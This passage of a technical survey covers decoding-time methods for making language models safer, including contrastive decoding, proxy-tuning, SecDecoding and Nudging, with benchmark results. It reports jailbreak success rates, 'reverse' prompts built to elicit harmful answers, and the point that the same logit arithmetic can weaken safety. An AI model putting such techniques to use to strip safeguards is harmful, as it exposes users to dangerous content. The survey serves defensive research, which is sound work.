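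Two of the rules address common faults of base models, which often repeat the user's question or carry on by inventing new ones.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval instructions against a copy of itself that Hewitt and colleagues had tuned on about 1,000 examples, up from 2.4% without them. Equal quality would give 50%, so the model with rules was still well below the tuned copy. Fine-tuning the model on only poems gave a similar win rate of 22.9%.

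Another test helps explain why so little is needed. Hewitt and colleagues paired instructions that had good answers and checked whether the model, given one instruction, assigned a higher probability to that instruction's answer than to the other's. The base Llama-2-7B did so for 80.4% of pairs and the tuned version for 77.4%. The base model already connects requests with suitable answers, but it assigns an even higher probability to other kinds of text, such as another question.

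AlpacaEval win rates measure general quality, not safety. The rules are also unlikely to help much with refusals, since they change the same 15 tokens by the same amount whether the prompt asks for a bomb recipe or a cake recipe. Any ability to tell these requests apart has to come from the base model. Better instruction following could even make the model more harmful, as it did when Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on the LIMA examples.

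### Subtracting a bad prompt

Another group of methods runs the same model twice at each step, under two different prompts, and uses the difference between the predictions. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, used an ordinary safety prompt and a "reverse" prompt that encourages harmful answers:

$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big[\,z(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\, z(y_t \mid \hat{s}, x, y_{<t})\,\big]$$

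Here $z$ stands for the model's logits, $s$ is the safety prompt, $\hat{s}$ is the reverse prompt, $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction.

The method penalises tokens that the reverse prompt makes likely. In an invented example, an answer can open only with "Sure" or "Sorry". Under the safety prompt their logits are 2 and 1.5, so "Sure" has a probability of 62%. Under the reverse prompt their logits are 3 and 0. Subtracting $\alpha = 0.5$ times the reverse-prompt logits from the safety-prompt logits gives 0.5 and 1.5, which raises the probability of "Sorry" from 38% to 73%.

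ROSE raised safety scores by up to 14 points in tests where the model wrote free answers. On SafetyBench, which is multiple-choice, the average gain was about one point. All ten models tested were instruction-tuned rather than base models, and four had also been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The method depends on the model responding differently to the two prompts. If the prompts made no difference, both sets of logits would equal $z$, and the formula would give $(1-\alpha)z$. For $\alpha$ below 1, this flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so greedy decoding would produce the same answer as before. Llama-3.1-8B hardly responded to a safety prompt, which suggests that subtraction would have little effect on it, although it might respond more strongly to a reverse prompt.

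Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, replaced the hand-written prompts with learned ones, which are sequences of vectors instead of words. An optimiser adjusts the safe prompt to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to give harmful answers, while keeping normal answers to harmless requests likely. It trains the adversarial prompt to make the model comply with harmful requests. This takes under three minutes per model and leaves the weights unchanged, but it is still training. The method also needed data from other models. ChatGPT wrote 200 instructions, and a Llama-2 model without safety training answered each under three different prompts.

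The team published the method again at the AAAI conference in 2026 under the title *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues). The table gives the share of harmless answers, averaged over five sets of 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Safety prompt only | Subtracting no prompt | Subtracting opposite prompt | Learned prompts |
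|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-7B | 41.6% | 60.2% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Average of all seven models | 71.4% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 92.4% |

Six of the seven models are instruction-tuned. Bloom-7B is probably the exception, since BLOOM is a base model and its tuned version is called BLOOMZ, though Zhang and colleagues describe it only as "weakly aligned". Bloom-7B gained 34 points but still finished last. Llama-2-uncensored, which learned to follow instructions from data without safety examples, gained 42 points and finished close to the safety-trained models. These results fit the idea that contrast works best when a model already follows instructions, but one older base model is weak evidence. Incoherent text may also have counted as harmless.

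Subtracting the predictions made with no system prompt worked about as well as subtracting those made under a harmful one. A reverse prompt may therefore be unnecessary, and exaggerating the effect of the safety prompt may be enough. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, built a method on this principle:

$$\log P = \log P_2 + k\,a\,(\log P_2 - \log P_1)$$

$P_1$ is the model's next-token probabilities for the request alone, $P_2$ is its probabilities when the prompt also contains an instruction such as to be harmless, and $k$ is a fixed strength. The factor $a$ depends on how badly the model does without help. The model first writes an ordinary answer, GPT-4.1 gives it a score $S$ of up to 100, and the program computes

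$$a = 2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-100/S}} - 0.5\right)$$

A perfect score gives $a = 0$ and no extra push, a score of 50 gives about 0.46, and a score of 20 gives about 0.96. Where $P_1$ and $P_2$ differ strongly, SDA also lowers the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely.

SDA therefore does involve a second model, GPT-4.1, which is much stronger than the target but contributes only a number. SDA has also not been shown to work on base models. Xia and Deng use "base models" to mean chat models without SDA. Their eight targets are versions of Llama-2-Chat, Vicuna and DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

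The gain in safety was modest. With GPT-4.1 as judge, SDA's wins on harmlessness exceeded its losses by an average of 11.5% of comparisons, ranging from −8.6% to 25.4% across individual models and test sets. The margin for helpfulness was 64.4%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because GPT-4.1 both set the strength of the correction and judged the result.

### Letting the model check its own text

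Ordinary decoding never takes back a token, so one bad choice can spoil the rest of an answer. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that treats the possible answers as a tree in which each node is a short run of tokens. The program adds a run, has the model evaluate its own text, and can return to an earlier point to try another branch. It leaves the weights fixed and uses no other model. Chawla and colleagues cite a published slowdown of 3.8 to 4.4 times.

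For this to work, the model must sometimes produce a safe continuation. If each attempt is safe with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts is safe is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Ten attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success when $p = 17\%$, but only about 10% when $p = 1\%$. RAIN's search is more sophisticated than independent attempts, but it can still only choose among continuations the model can produce.

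The model must also rate safe continuations above unsafe ones. If its ratings were no better than chance, the search would return safe text no more often than ordinary sampling, however many branches it tried. Rating text also requires the model to follow instructions, which base models do poorly.

Chawla and colleagues argue that RAIN is unsuited to specialist models because fine-tuning for a domain removes the safety knowledge that the ratings depend on, but they do not report testing RAIN on their own models. The case is less clear for base models, since the three that Kissane and colleagues examined could already refuse requests and had some ability to tell when to refuse. Self-correction might well improve such a model. It helps much less if a model rarely refuses and cannot judge its own answers, in which case the safety signal has to come from outside the model.

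## Can a small tuned model's logits stand in for tuning a large one?

A small model that a developer has already tuned is one outside source of a safety signal. Having it write the answer alone would not use the large model's knowledge. Instead, a decoder can subtract the untuned small model's logits from the tuned one's at each step and add the difference to the large model's logits.

### Tuning as reweighting

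The argument for this starts from the goal of preference training. The developer wants answers that earn a high reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good answer $y$ is as a reply to prompt $x$, without letting the model drift far from the base model. A common way to write this goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

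Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over its own answers, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against it. The best possible $\pi$ has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the first term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

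The ideal tuned model's answer probabilities are therefore the base model's, each multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled to sum to 1. As an invented example, suppose a base model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and otherwise complies, and that the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of refusal is multiplied by about 7.4 and is 45% after rescaling. With $\beta = 0.25$, the multiplier is about 55 and the probability is 86%.

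Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, run this formula backwards. Take any tuned model and the base model it came from, and define the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

With this reward, $Z(x)$ equals 1 and the formula gives exactly the tuned model. The log-ratio therefore acts as a reward that summarises what tuning changed, even if the developer never used reinforcement learning.

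This is true by construction, so it says nothing yet about other models. The next step does make a claim. Mitchell and colleagues take the ratio from a small pair of models and apply it to a large base model:

$$\tilde{\pi}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large base}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{small tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small base}}(y \mid x)}$$

This method is called emulated fine-tuning. One example in the paper is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model can tell that the answer should be a place, but not which place. The large base model has learned the facts but might give his year of birth instead. The ratio of the small tuned model's probabilities to those of its base version favours places over years, and the large model's probabilities then favour the correct place.

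The method assumes that tuning makes the same answers more likely in a small model as in a large one. This is plausible for refusing to explain how to build a bomb, but less so for a long calculation that the small model cannot follow.

Mitchell and colleagues also approximate the formula by applying it one token at a time and rescaling at each step. The formula covers whole answers, and no program can add up every possible answer to find the exact rescaling factor. An exact token-by-token version would also weight each token by the scores of the answers that could follow it. That weight is always 1 when the target and the small pair share a base model, but here they don't, so it can differ from 1.

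### Adding the difference to the logits

In terms of logits, the one-token version is a simple sum:

$$\tilde{s} = s_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\big(s_{\text{small tuned}} - s_{\text{small base}}\big)$$

The term in brackets is the logit offset, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives Mitchell and colleagues' formula. Here is an invented example with three possible opening tokens after a harmful request, where "I" could begin "I cannot".

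| Token | Target logit | Small tuned | Small base | Offset | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 | 1 | 67% | 5% |
| "I" | 1 | 3 | 0 | +3 | 4 | 9% | 91% |
| "The" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 24% | 5% |

The subtraction removes what the two small models have in common, including most of their factual knowledge and errors. If their logits are identical for every token, the offset is zero and the target model's next-token distribution doesn't change.

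The size of the effect depends on the target as well as the offset. At half strength ($\alpha = 0.5$), "I" reaches only 51%. If the target's logit for "Sure" had been much higher, at 8, the full offset would still leave "Sure" at 88%. An offset that makes one base model refuse may therefore fail on another that assigns a higher probability to complying.

### From detoxifying GPT-2 to tuning Llama-2

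Before the formula was used as a substitute for instruction tuning, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used it in *DExperts* to stop GPT-2 from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments and another on about 160,000 toxic ones, then added the difference between the two copies' logits to those of GPT-2 Large, with $\alpha = 2$.

The test used 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 short continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52.0% to 12.8%, or to 11.8% with a pair of smaller copies. Using the non-toxic copy alone reduced it only to 46.4%, so most of the improvement came from subtracting the toxic model.

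DExperts only selects from tokens to which the target model already gives high probability, in this case those that make up the top 90%. This filter keeps out nonsense, but it could also block refusals. If a base model gives "I" or "Sorry" almost no probability, the filter removes the token before the offset can raise its probability.

Alisa Liu, the first author of *DExperts*, also led the work on proxy-tuning, which adds the offset to every token in the vocabulary and needs no setting for its strength. Liu and colleagues subtracted the logits of Llama-2-7B from those of Llama-2-7B-Chat and used the difference to steer the base versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. They ran five tests:

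- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model.
- GSM is another name for GSM8K.
- ToxiGen uses lists of hateful statements about 14 groups of people, and a classifier scores what the model adds.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and it counts as two tests because the team used both a multiple-choice and an open-ended version.

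| Test | 7B instruct | 13B base | 13B guided | 13B instruct | 70B base | 70B guided | 70B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5% | 2.1% | 83.4% | 87.3% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM, solved | 23.0% | 6.6% | 26.4% | 32.4% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| ToxiGen, toxic | 0.0% | 70.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 38.6% | 57.4% | 61.6% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
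| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3% | 49.1% | 82.0% | 80.4% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

The best-known summary figure is that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and instruct models, but this is an average over very different tests. The most striking result, the fall in toxic continuations from 67.4% to zero, is also the least demanding, since the 7B guide produced no toxic text by itself. It does show that the guide's behaviour carries over to a model ten times its size.

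The method worked much less well on mathematics, where the guided 70B model solved 32.0% of the problems, compared with 23.0% for the guide and 51.8% for the instruct model. The shortfall was also larger at 70B than at 13B. Tuning a large model probably brings out reasoning that a 7B model lacks, so the difference between two 7B models' logits cannot contain it.

A guide trained for the task did better. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on GSM's training problems, it scored 40.6% by itself and raised the 70B base model's score to 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for a 70B model fine-tuned the same way. The training solutions put four hash marks before the final number, an unusual format that only the small model had learned, and more than 99.7% of the guided answers used it. An offset can therefore make a large model write tokens it would otherwise almost never choose, which is encouraging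 for transferring refusals.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about safety. ToxiGen measures whether a model joins in with hateful statements, but none of the five tests measures whether it refuses dangerous requests or wrongly refuses harmless ones, so both questions were still open when others re-tested the method's safety in 2026.

The prompts also complicate the comparison. The 7B guide received each question in its chat format, while the two base models received plain text. On TruthfulQA, the guide also had a system prompt with instructions to be honest and avoid harmful content. This is a sensible way to use the method, but the offset, and therefore the guided score, reflects the prompts as well as the small model's tuning.

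### Turning the guidance up and down

Because the offset is added while the model generates text, an operator can change its strength, $\alpha$, without training anything. Liu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0 on the open-ended TruthfulQA questions. The share of truthful answers kept rising with $\alpha$, but the share of informative answers peaked at $\alpha = 0.4$. Stronger guidance probably makes the model decline to answer more often, which this test counts as truthful. The result is therefore an early sign of the over-refusal problem.

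Mitchell and colleagues built a more specific control with two small guides. They started from Llama-2-7B and trained one copy on preferences for helpful answers and another on preferences for harmless ones. They then mixed the two rewards:

$$r_\lambda = \lambda\, r_{\text{help}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{safe}}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ only helpfulness counts, and at $\lambda = 0$ only harmlessness. The two goals conflict on requests such as how to steal a neighbour's guitars. As $\lambda$ moved between these extremes, helpfulness and the share of harmful answers, both judged by GPT-4, changed smoothly together. Replacing the 7B target with Llama-2-70B made answers more helpful at any given level of harm.

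Changing $\lambda$ is useful for an operator who needs a stricter model for one service than for another, but the operator still faces a trade-off. The harmlessness guide can respond differently to a harmful request only if it detects that the request is harmful, and changing $\lambda$ does not improve its detection.

In other experiments with Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon models, the team combined pretraining at one size with tuning at another and had GPT-4 rate the answers to everyday and factual questions. Guiding a large base model with a small pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the size of the tuned pair. Refusing well depends on understanding the user's intention, so it may follow the same pattern as helpfulness, but the comparison did not cover harmlessness.

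### When the guide is too weak

A small model's logit offset can make a large model worse if the small model is weak enough. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-13B with tuned versions of the 1.1B-parameter TinyLlama. Proxy-tuning lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 39.9% on MMLU and from 46.1% to 31.5% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. With tuned 7B models instead, accuracy rose to 56.2% on MMLU and 61.0% on TruthfulQA.

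Fan and colleagues blame part of this on the fixed strength of the offset. Their alternative picks a new $\alpha$ for each token, so that guidance moves the large model about as far from its original predictions as tuning moved the small one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{P}\,\|\,P) \approx D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,Q)$$

$P$ and $\tilde{P}$ are the large model's probabilities before and after guidance, and $Q$ and $Q_{\text{tuned}}$ are the small model's before and after tuning. The method also matches the divergences in the opposite direction. With the TinyLlama guides, it scored 48.3% on MMLU and 37.1% on TruthfulQA, better than proxy-tuning but still worse than no guidance. Adjusting the strength limits the damage from a poor guide but does not improve the guide's knowledge.

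*CoGate* (2026), a paper on generating secure code, identifies a related weakness. The offset depends only on the difference between the two small models, so it doesn't show whether the tuned one is confident. Suppose the tuned model gives a token a probability of 0.2%, and so would hardly ever choose it, while the untuned model gives it 0.01%. The ratio is 20, which adds about 3 to the token's logit, the same increase that "I" received in the earlier example.

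Mitchell and colleagues tried to limit such effects with a filter that left the small tuned model's probabilities unchanged for tokens to which that model gave low probability. The mildest filter reduced factual errors per answer only slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289, and stricter ones raised them to about 0.35. Unreliable ratios may be rare in ordinary questions and answers, but this test did not examine whether they are also rare after harmful prompts, where the two small models' predictions differ most.

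### A pair trained only for safety

An ordinary instruct model differs from its base model in many ways besides safety. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, wanted an offset that carried little else. They fine-tuned a small model on 36 harmful prompts with safe answers and 18 harmless prompts with the model's own answers, which kept its behaviour on ordinary requests close to what it had been. The method then adds the difference between the small model's tuned and untuned versions to the target, with a strength that changes at every token:

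$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{base}}\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d_t}\big)\,e^{-\gamma(t-1)}$$

Here $t$ is the position in the answer, and $d_t$ measures how much the two small models differ on a fixed set of safety tokens, such as those that begin a refusal. $\beta$ sets how sensitive the strength is to this difference and is unrelated to the $\beta$ of preference training. With the paper's settings ($\alpha_{\text{base}} = 10$, $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 0.05$), a difference of 0.5 at the first token gives a strength of 9.9, and a difference of 0.01 gives about 1. The last factor halves the strength roughly every 14 tokens, because the safety signal is concentrated at the start of an answer.

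The team took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and disguised them with seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The guide models had 1.5 billion parameters for the Qwen2 targets and 1 billion for the Llama-3 targets.

| Target model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 88% | 8% |
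| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90% | 12% |

The Llama-3 targets were versions whose safety training had been deliberately removed, and the 72B Qwen2 target was also an unaligned version, so none of them was a straightforward base model. The experiment therefore shows that refusals can be restored in models that had already learned to follow instructions, which is arguably easier than teaching a base model both to follow instructions and to refuse.

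The refusal count also makes SecDecoding look better than it is, because the team counted refusals by matching responses against a list of phrases, and SecDecoding raises the probability of the tokens that begin those phrases.

Qwen2-7B remained almost as useful, with its average rating for answers to general instructions falling from 4.34 to 4.32 out of 5. Llama-3-8B lost more, with its accuracy on TruthfulQA falling from 51.9% to 43.2%, although its MMLU score hardly changed. The tests did not include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal.

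The arithmetic itself has no preferred direction, and the same operation can also weaken a model's safety.

### Carrying over long reasoning

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tested logit offsets on a behaviour that extends over thousands of tokens, whereas a refusal can be settled in a few. Reasoning models generate long solutions that include checking for mistakes and trying again. The team's method, ThinkLogit, added the difference in logits between a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and its base model to the logits of Qwen2.5-32B.

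Across six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the target averaged 35.0% alone, the guide averaged 33.1%, and the two together averaged 42.5%. The guided model also used words that mark a change of course, such as "Wait", which the target rarely used on its own. Artificially lengthening the target's answers did not give the same improvement, so the guided model's longer answers were not the main cause.

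The combination did better than either model alone, which would be hard to explain if the guide were only replacing the large model's answers with its own. But a 32B model fully trained for this kind of reasoning did better still, averaging 60.2%. As in proxy-tuning's arithmetic results, the offset transferred a way of working through problems, but not all of the ability that training the large model directly brings out.

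Zhang and colleagues also adapted the guide to its target. They collected problems that only one of the two models had solved, then trained the guide to prefer the correct solution, whichever model had written it. This improved the mathematics scores by a further 3.7% in relative terms but did not help with programming, probably because all the training problems were mathematical. The equivalent for safety would be to train a guide on the requests its particular target handles badly. That might work well, but it would make the guide somewhat less convenient to reuse with other targets.

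### Matching vocabularies and getting the logits

Liu and colleagues could use Llama-2-7B to steer Llama-2-70B because the two share a vocabulary. Models from different families may not, and the obvious fix is to translate between their vocabularies.

When the guide and target have different vocabularies, ThinkLogit matches tokens whose spellings differ by the fewest letters. This let the Qwen guide improve targets from three other developers, in one case by 25.9 percentage points on a mathematics test. SecDecoding instead splits each of the guide's tokens into the target's tokens and divides the probability among them. It also got good results across model families, but it occasionally failed when the guide and target favoured different wordings of a refusal. Combining the two models can then lower the probability of both wordings and leave an unsafe token more likely than either.

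Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid translating between vocabularies by making every model predict bytes, the small units in which computers store text (a plain English letter takes one). If the text so far ends in "hypot", the model might be partway through the single token "hypothesis", or it might have split the word into several tokens. The method finds every valid way of cutting the text into tokens, including tokens that run past its end, and adds up their probabilities for each possible next byte. Models with different vocabularies then predict from the same small set of bytes, so the logit offset works as before.

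The team used this to steer Llama-3.1-8B with the difference between OLMo2-1B-Instruct and OLMo2-1B, which come from another developer and use a different vocabulary.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo2-1B-Instruct | Guided Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| GSM8K, solved | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU, correct | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

On GSM8K and MMLU, the guided model did far better than the base model or its guide alone. Some of that gain must come from knowledge the base model had but could not show in the required format, since its 27.8% on MMLU is close to guessing among four options. On open-ended instructions, the guided model only matched its guide, so the larger model's extra capacity made no visible difference.

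The method is slower because it works byte by byte, and an English token covers about 4.5 characters on average. The comparison did not include safety tests. In principle, though, byte-level prediction lets a developer reuse a small safety-tuned pair on almost any open-weight target with a common type of tokeniser.

Closed models pose a different problem because their owners rarely reveal all the logits. When Liu and colleagues tried to steer GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface showed only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so they could use the offset only for multiple-choice questions with a one-letter answer. An offset from a small model trained on recent news raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about current events from 54.2% to 56.5%.

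*SecDecoding* reports near-perfect protection for GPT-3.5 using the same five probabilities. However, its GPT-3.5 rows for no defence, SecDecoding and two of the three other defences are identical to those for Qwen2-7B, so one set may have been copied in place of the other.

### Subtracting weights instead

If the target's weights are available, the same idea works one level down:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + (\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

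Each $\theta$ is the full list of a model's weights. *Chat Vector* (2023) applies this to languages other than English. The method subtracts the weights of Llama-2 from those of its chat version, then adds the difference to a copy of Llama-2 further pretrained in the new language. The copy can then follow instructions without going through the usual tuning stages in that language.

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) uses weight arithmetic to restore safety damaged by fine-tuning. Adding a "safety vector" to Llama-2 models cut the rate of unsafe answers from 22.2% to 4.3% after full fine-tuning, and from 33.6% to 12.2% after fine-tuning that trained only a small number of parameters. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) presents weight arithmetic as a way to post-train a large model at zero cost.

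Weight arithmetic produces a single ordinary model that needs no extra computation at decoding time. It may well be the better choice for an organisation that controls the weights and has a matching tuned model. However, every weight in the difference needs a counterpart in the target model. The weights of a 7B model don't correspond to those of a 70B model in this way, whereas their logits refer to the same vocabulary. Weight arithmetic can therefore transfer tuning between related models of the same size, but not from a small model to a large one.

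### The price of running three models

A logit offset needs predictions from the target and both small models for every token. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B with the offset took about 2.4 times as long as its instruct counterpart, and Llama-2-70B about 1.5 times as long. The difference makes sense, since two 7B models more than double the parameter count of a 13B system but add only a fifth to that of a 70B one. Running the three models in parallel on separate processors removed most of the delay in a trial version, but required more hardware.

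Another way to save time is to let the small tuned model write several tokens ahead. The large and small base models then check them all at once, and the program keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement. Mitchell and colleagues made guided Llama-2-70B nearly 2.5 times faster this way without changing its output. With the same technique, SecDecoding ran at 5.6 tokens per second on Qwen2-72B, compared with 3.7 for the unguided model.

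These savings are possible because the offset usually leaves the large model's top choice unchanged. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it changed the 13B model's top choice at between 13.5% and 24.6% of positions, most often near the start of an answer. Applying the offset only to the first few tokens had limited success because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly. A method that uses less compute would have to find the later positions where the offset is still needed.

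## Is it enough to guide the base model only where it is uncertain?

Fei and colleagues found that tuning most often changes the base model's choice of words where that model is uncertain. Their method, Nudging, therefore calls on a small instruct model only at those points. It inserts the instruct model's words directly, so it needs no untuned small model and no subtraction of logits.

### How Nudging works

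The program builds an answer by repeating these steps:

1. The base model predicts the next token. If its top token has a probability of at least $\gamma$, usually 0.3 or 0.4, the program accepts that token and returns to the start.
2. If the probability is lower, the program gives the guide the question and the answer so far, and the guide writes up to 16 tokens.
3. If the guide finishes the answer within those 16 tokens, the program adds all of them and stops.
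4. Otherwise, the program adds only the guide's first word, and the base model continues from there.

One test question asks how many slices of apple three siblings ate if the first ate one slice, the second ate one more than the first, and the third ate one more than the second. Llama-2-70B alone wrote "1 + 1 + 1 = 3" and then started repeating the question. With Nudging, it first wrote that it would solve the problem step by step, and it reached the correct total of six.

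Step 3 includes the look-ahead because base models often continue past the end of an answer. It could also matter for safety. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" fits within 16 tokens, so the program would add the whole sentence and end the answer. With a longer refusal, the program would add only the first word, and the base model would have to continue from "I", which can begin a helpful answer as easily as a refusal. Something similar happened when a user asked Gemma-2-27B with Nudging for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. It replied "You are a helpful assistant", the opening line of its own prompt.

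Nudging inserts whole words because a single token can be only part of a word. On GSM8K, the Llama-2 guide mostly began with "Sure", and the base model then tended to add "ly" to make "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Nudging instead takes the guide's text up to the next space, so it inserts "Sure," with the comma, which the base model cannot turn into another word. Using words also allows the guide and base model to come from different model families, since the program passes plain text between them and each model tokenizes it in its own way.

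### What a few words can do

Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on 11 sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model and guide | Base alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Instruct counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, 7B guide | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B, 2B guide | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo-7B, 1B guide | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

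In most cases the guide supplied only about a tenth of the tokens. For Gemma-2 it supplied about 5%, so the base model probably scored 12.4% more because it failed to answer in a usable form than because it lacked knowledge. Sometimes the pair succeeded where both models failed alone. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together, Gemma-2-27B solved 6.7% of the problems and its guide solved 4.7%. With Nudging, the pair solved 86.0%, compared with 82.0% for the instruct counterpart. A larger guide made little difference, but a larger base model helped a lot.

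Guides from other developers also worked. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the guide, Gemma-2-27B solved 65.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 25.5% for the guide alone and 74.6% with a guide from its own family.

The results for Llama-3 were less encouraging. Nudging raised Llama-3-70B from 39.7% to 68.5% on GSM8K, but the 8B guide scored 73.3% by itself. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Meta's more extensive post-training, which improved the small model's mathematics and coding as well as its style. If small instruct models keep improving in this way, running the guide alone will often use less compute and be more accurate than using it to steer a large base model.

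Fei and colleagues tested safety with just-eval-instruct, which includes 200 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the nudged models' answers to open-ended instructions, giving averages out of 5 of 4.24 for Llama-2, 4.41 for Gemma-2 and 3.28 for OLMo. The team reports that Nudging made the base models much safer, and about as safe as their instruct counterparts. This is good evidence that a small guide can get a large base model to refuse harmful requests, at least when they are undisguised. The test has no harmless requests that look harmful, so it would not detect over-refusal.

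### Faster than proxy-tuning, and more accurate?

On 200 questions from each of the 11 sets, Nudging averaged 58.0% with Llama-2, against 53.2% for proxy-tuning. The gap was larger with Gemma-2 (70.9% against 61.2%) and similar with OLMo (42.0% against 36.3%). Proxy-tuning was slightly better on some sets, including GSM8K with Gemma-2.

The comparison probably understates how well proxy-tuning works, because Fei and colleagues applied the logit offset only to tokens that were among the top 100 for all three models. They did this to save computation and because commercial services reveal few probabilities. The restriction could exclude tokens that the base model ranks very low, for which an offset is most useful.

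Nudging was also about 18 times faster than proxy-tuning in a test on 100 GSM8K questions. The test used a version that requested text from a model server, which slowed proxy-tuning because it needed new requests for every token and the server had to reprocess the whole text each time. A local version of Nudging that stored earlier computations ran at 87% of the speed of Llama-2-70B alone, taking about 15% longer per answer. Liu and colleagues had measured an increase of about 50% for proxy-tuning with a model of that size, so Nudging's practical speed advantage is much smaller than 18 times.

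The server version wastes a lot of text. The base model writes $L = 16$ tokens per request, and the program discards everything from the first uncertain token onwards. If an answer contains $N$ insertions from the guide and $B$ tokens from the base model, each insertion wastes at most $L$ tokens, so the wasted share of the base model's output is at most

$$\frac{NL}{B + NL}$$

With Llama-2 on just-eval-instruct, the guide supplied 15.7% of the answer, which gives a limit of 74.9%. The measured share was 73.3%. Nudging is therefore most efficient when the base model rarely needs guidance.

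### Guides that make the target worse

Nudging uses the guide's word whether or not it is a good choice. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested how much this matters with nine pairs made from nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The six benchmarks covered mathematics, knowledge, science questions, truthfulness and safety.

Some guides improved the target model and others made it worse. When a Qwen model guided another Qwen model, the score fell on all six benchmarks. One possible reason is that Qwen3-8B-Base already behaves much like a tuned model, so a guide with 1.7 billion parameters could improve its output only a little and had many chances to make it worse. Llama and Gemma guides did better, both with targets from their own family and with targets from other families.

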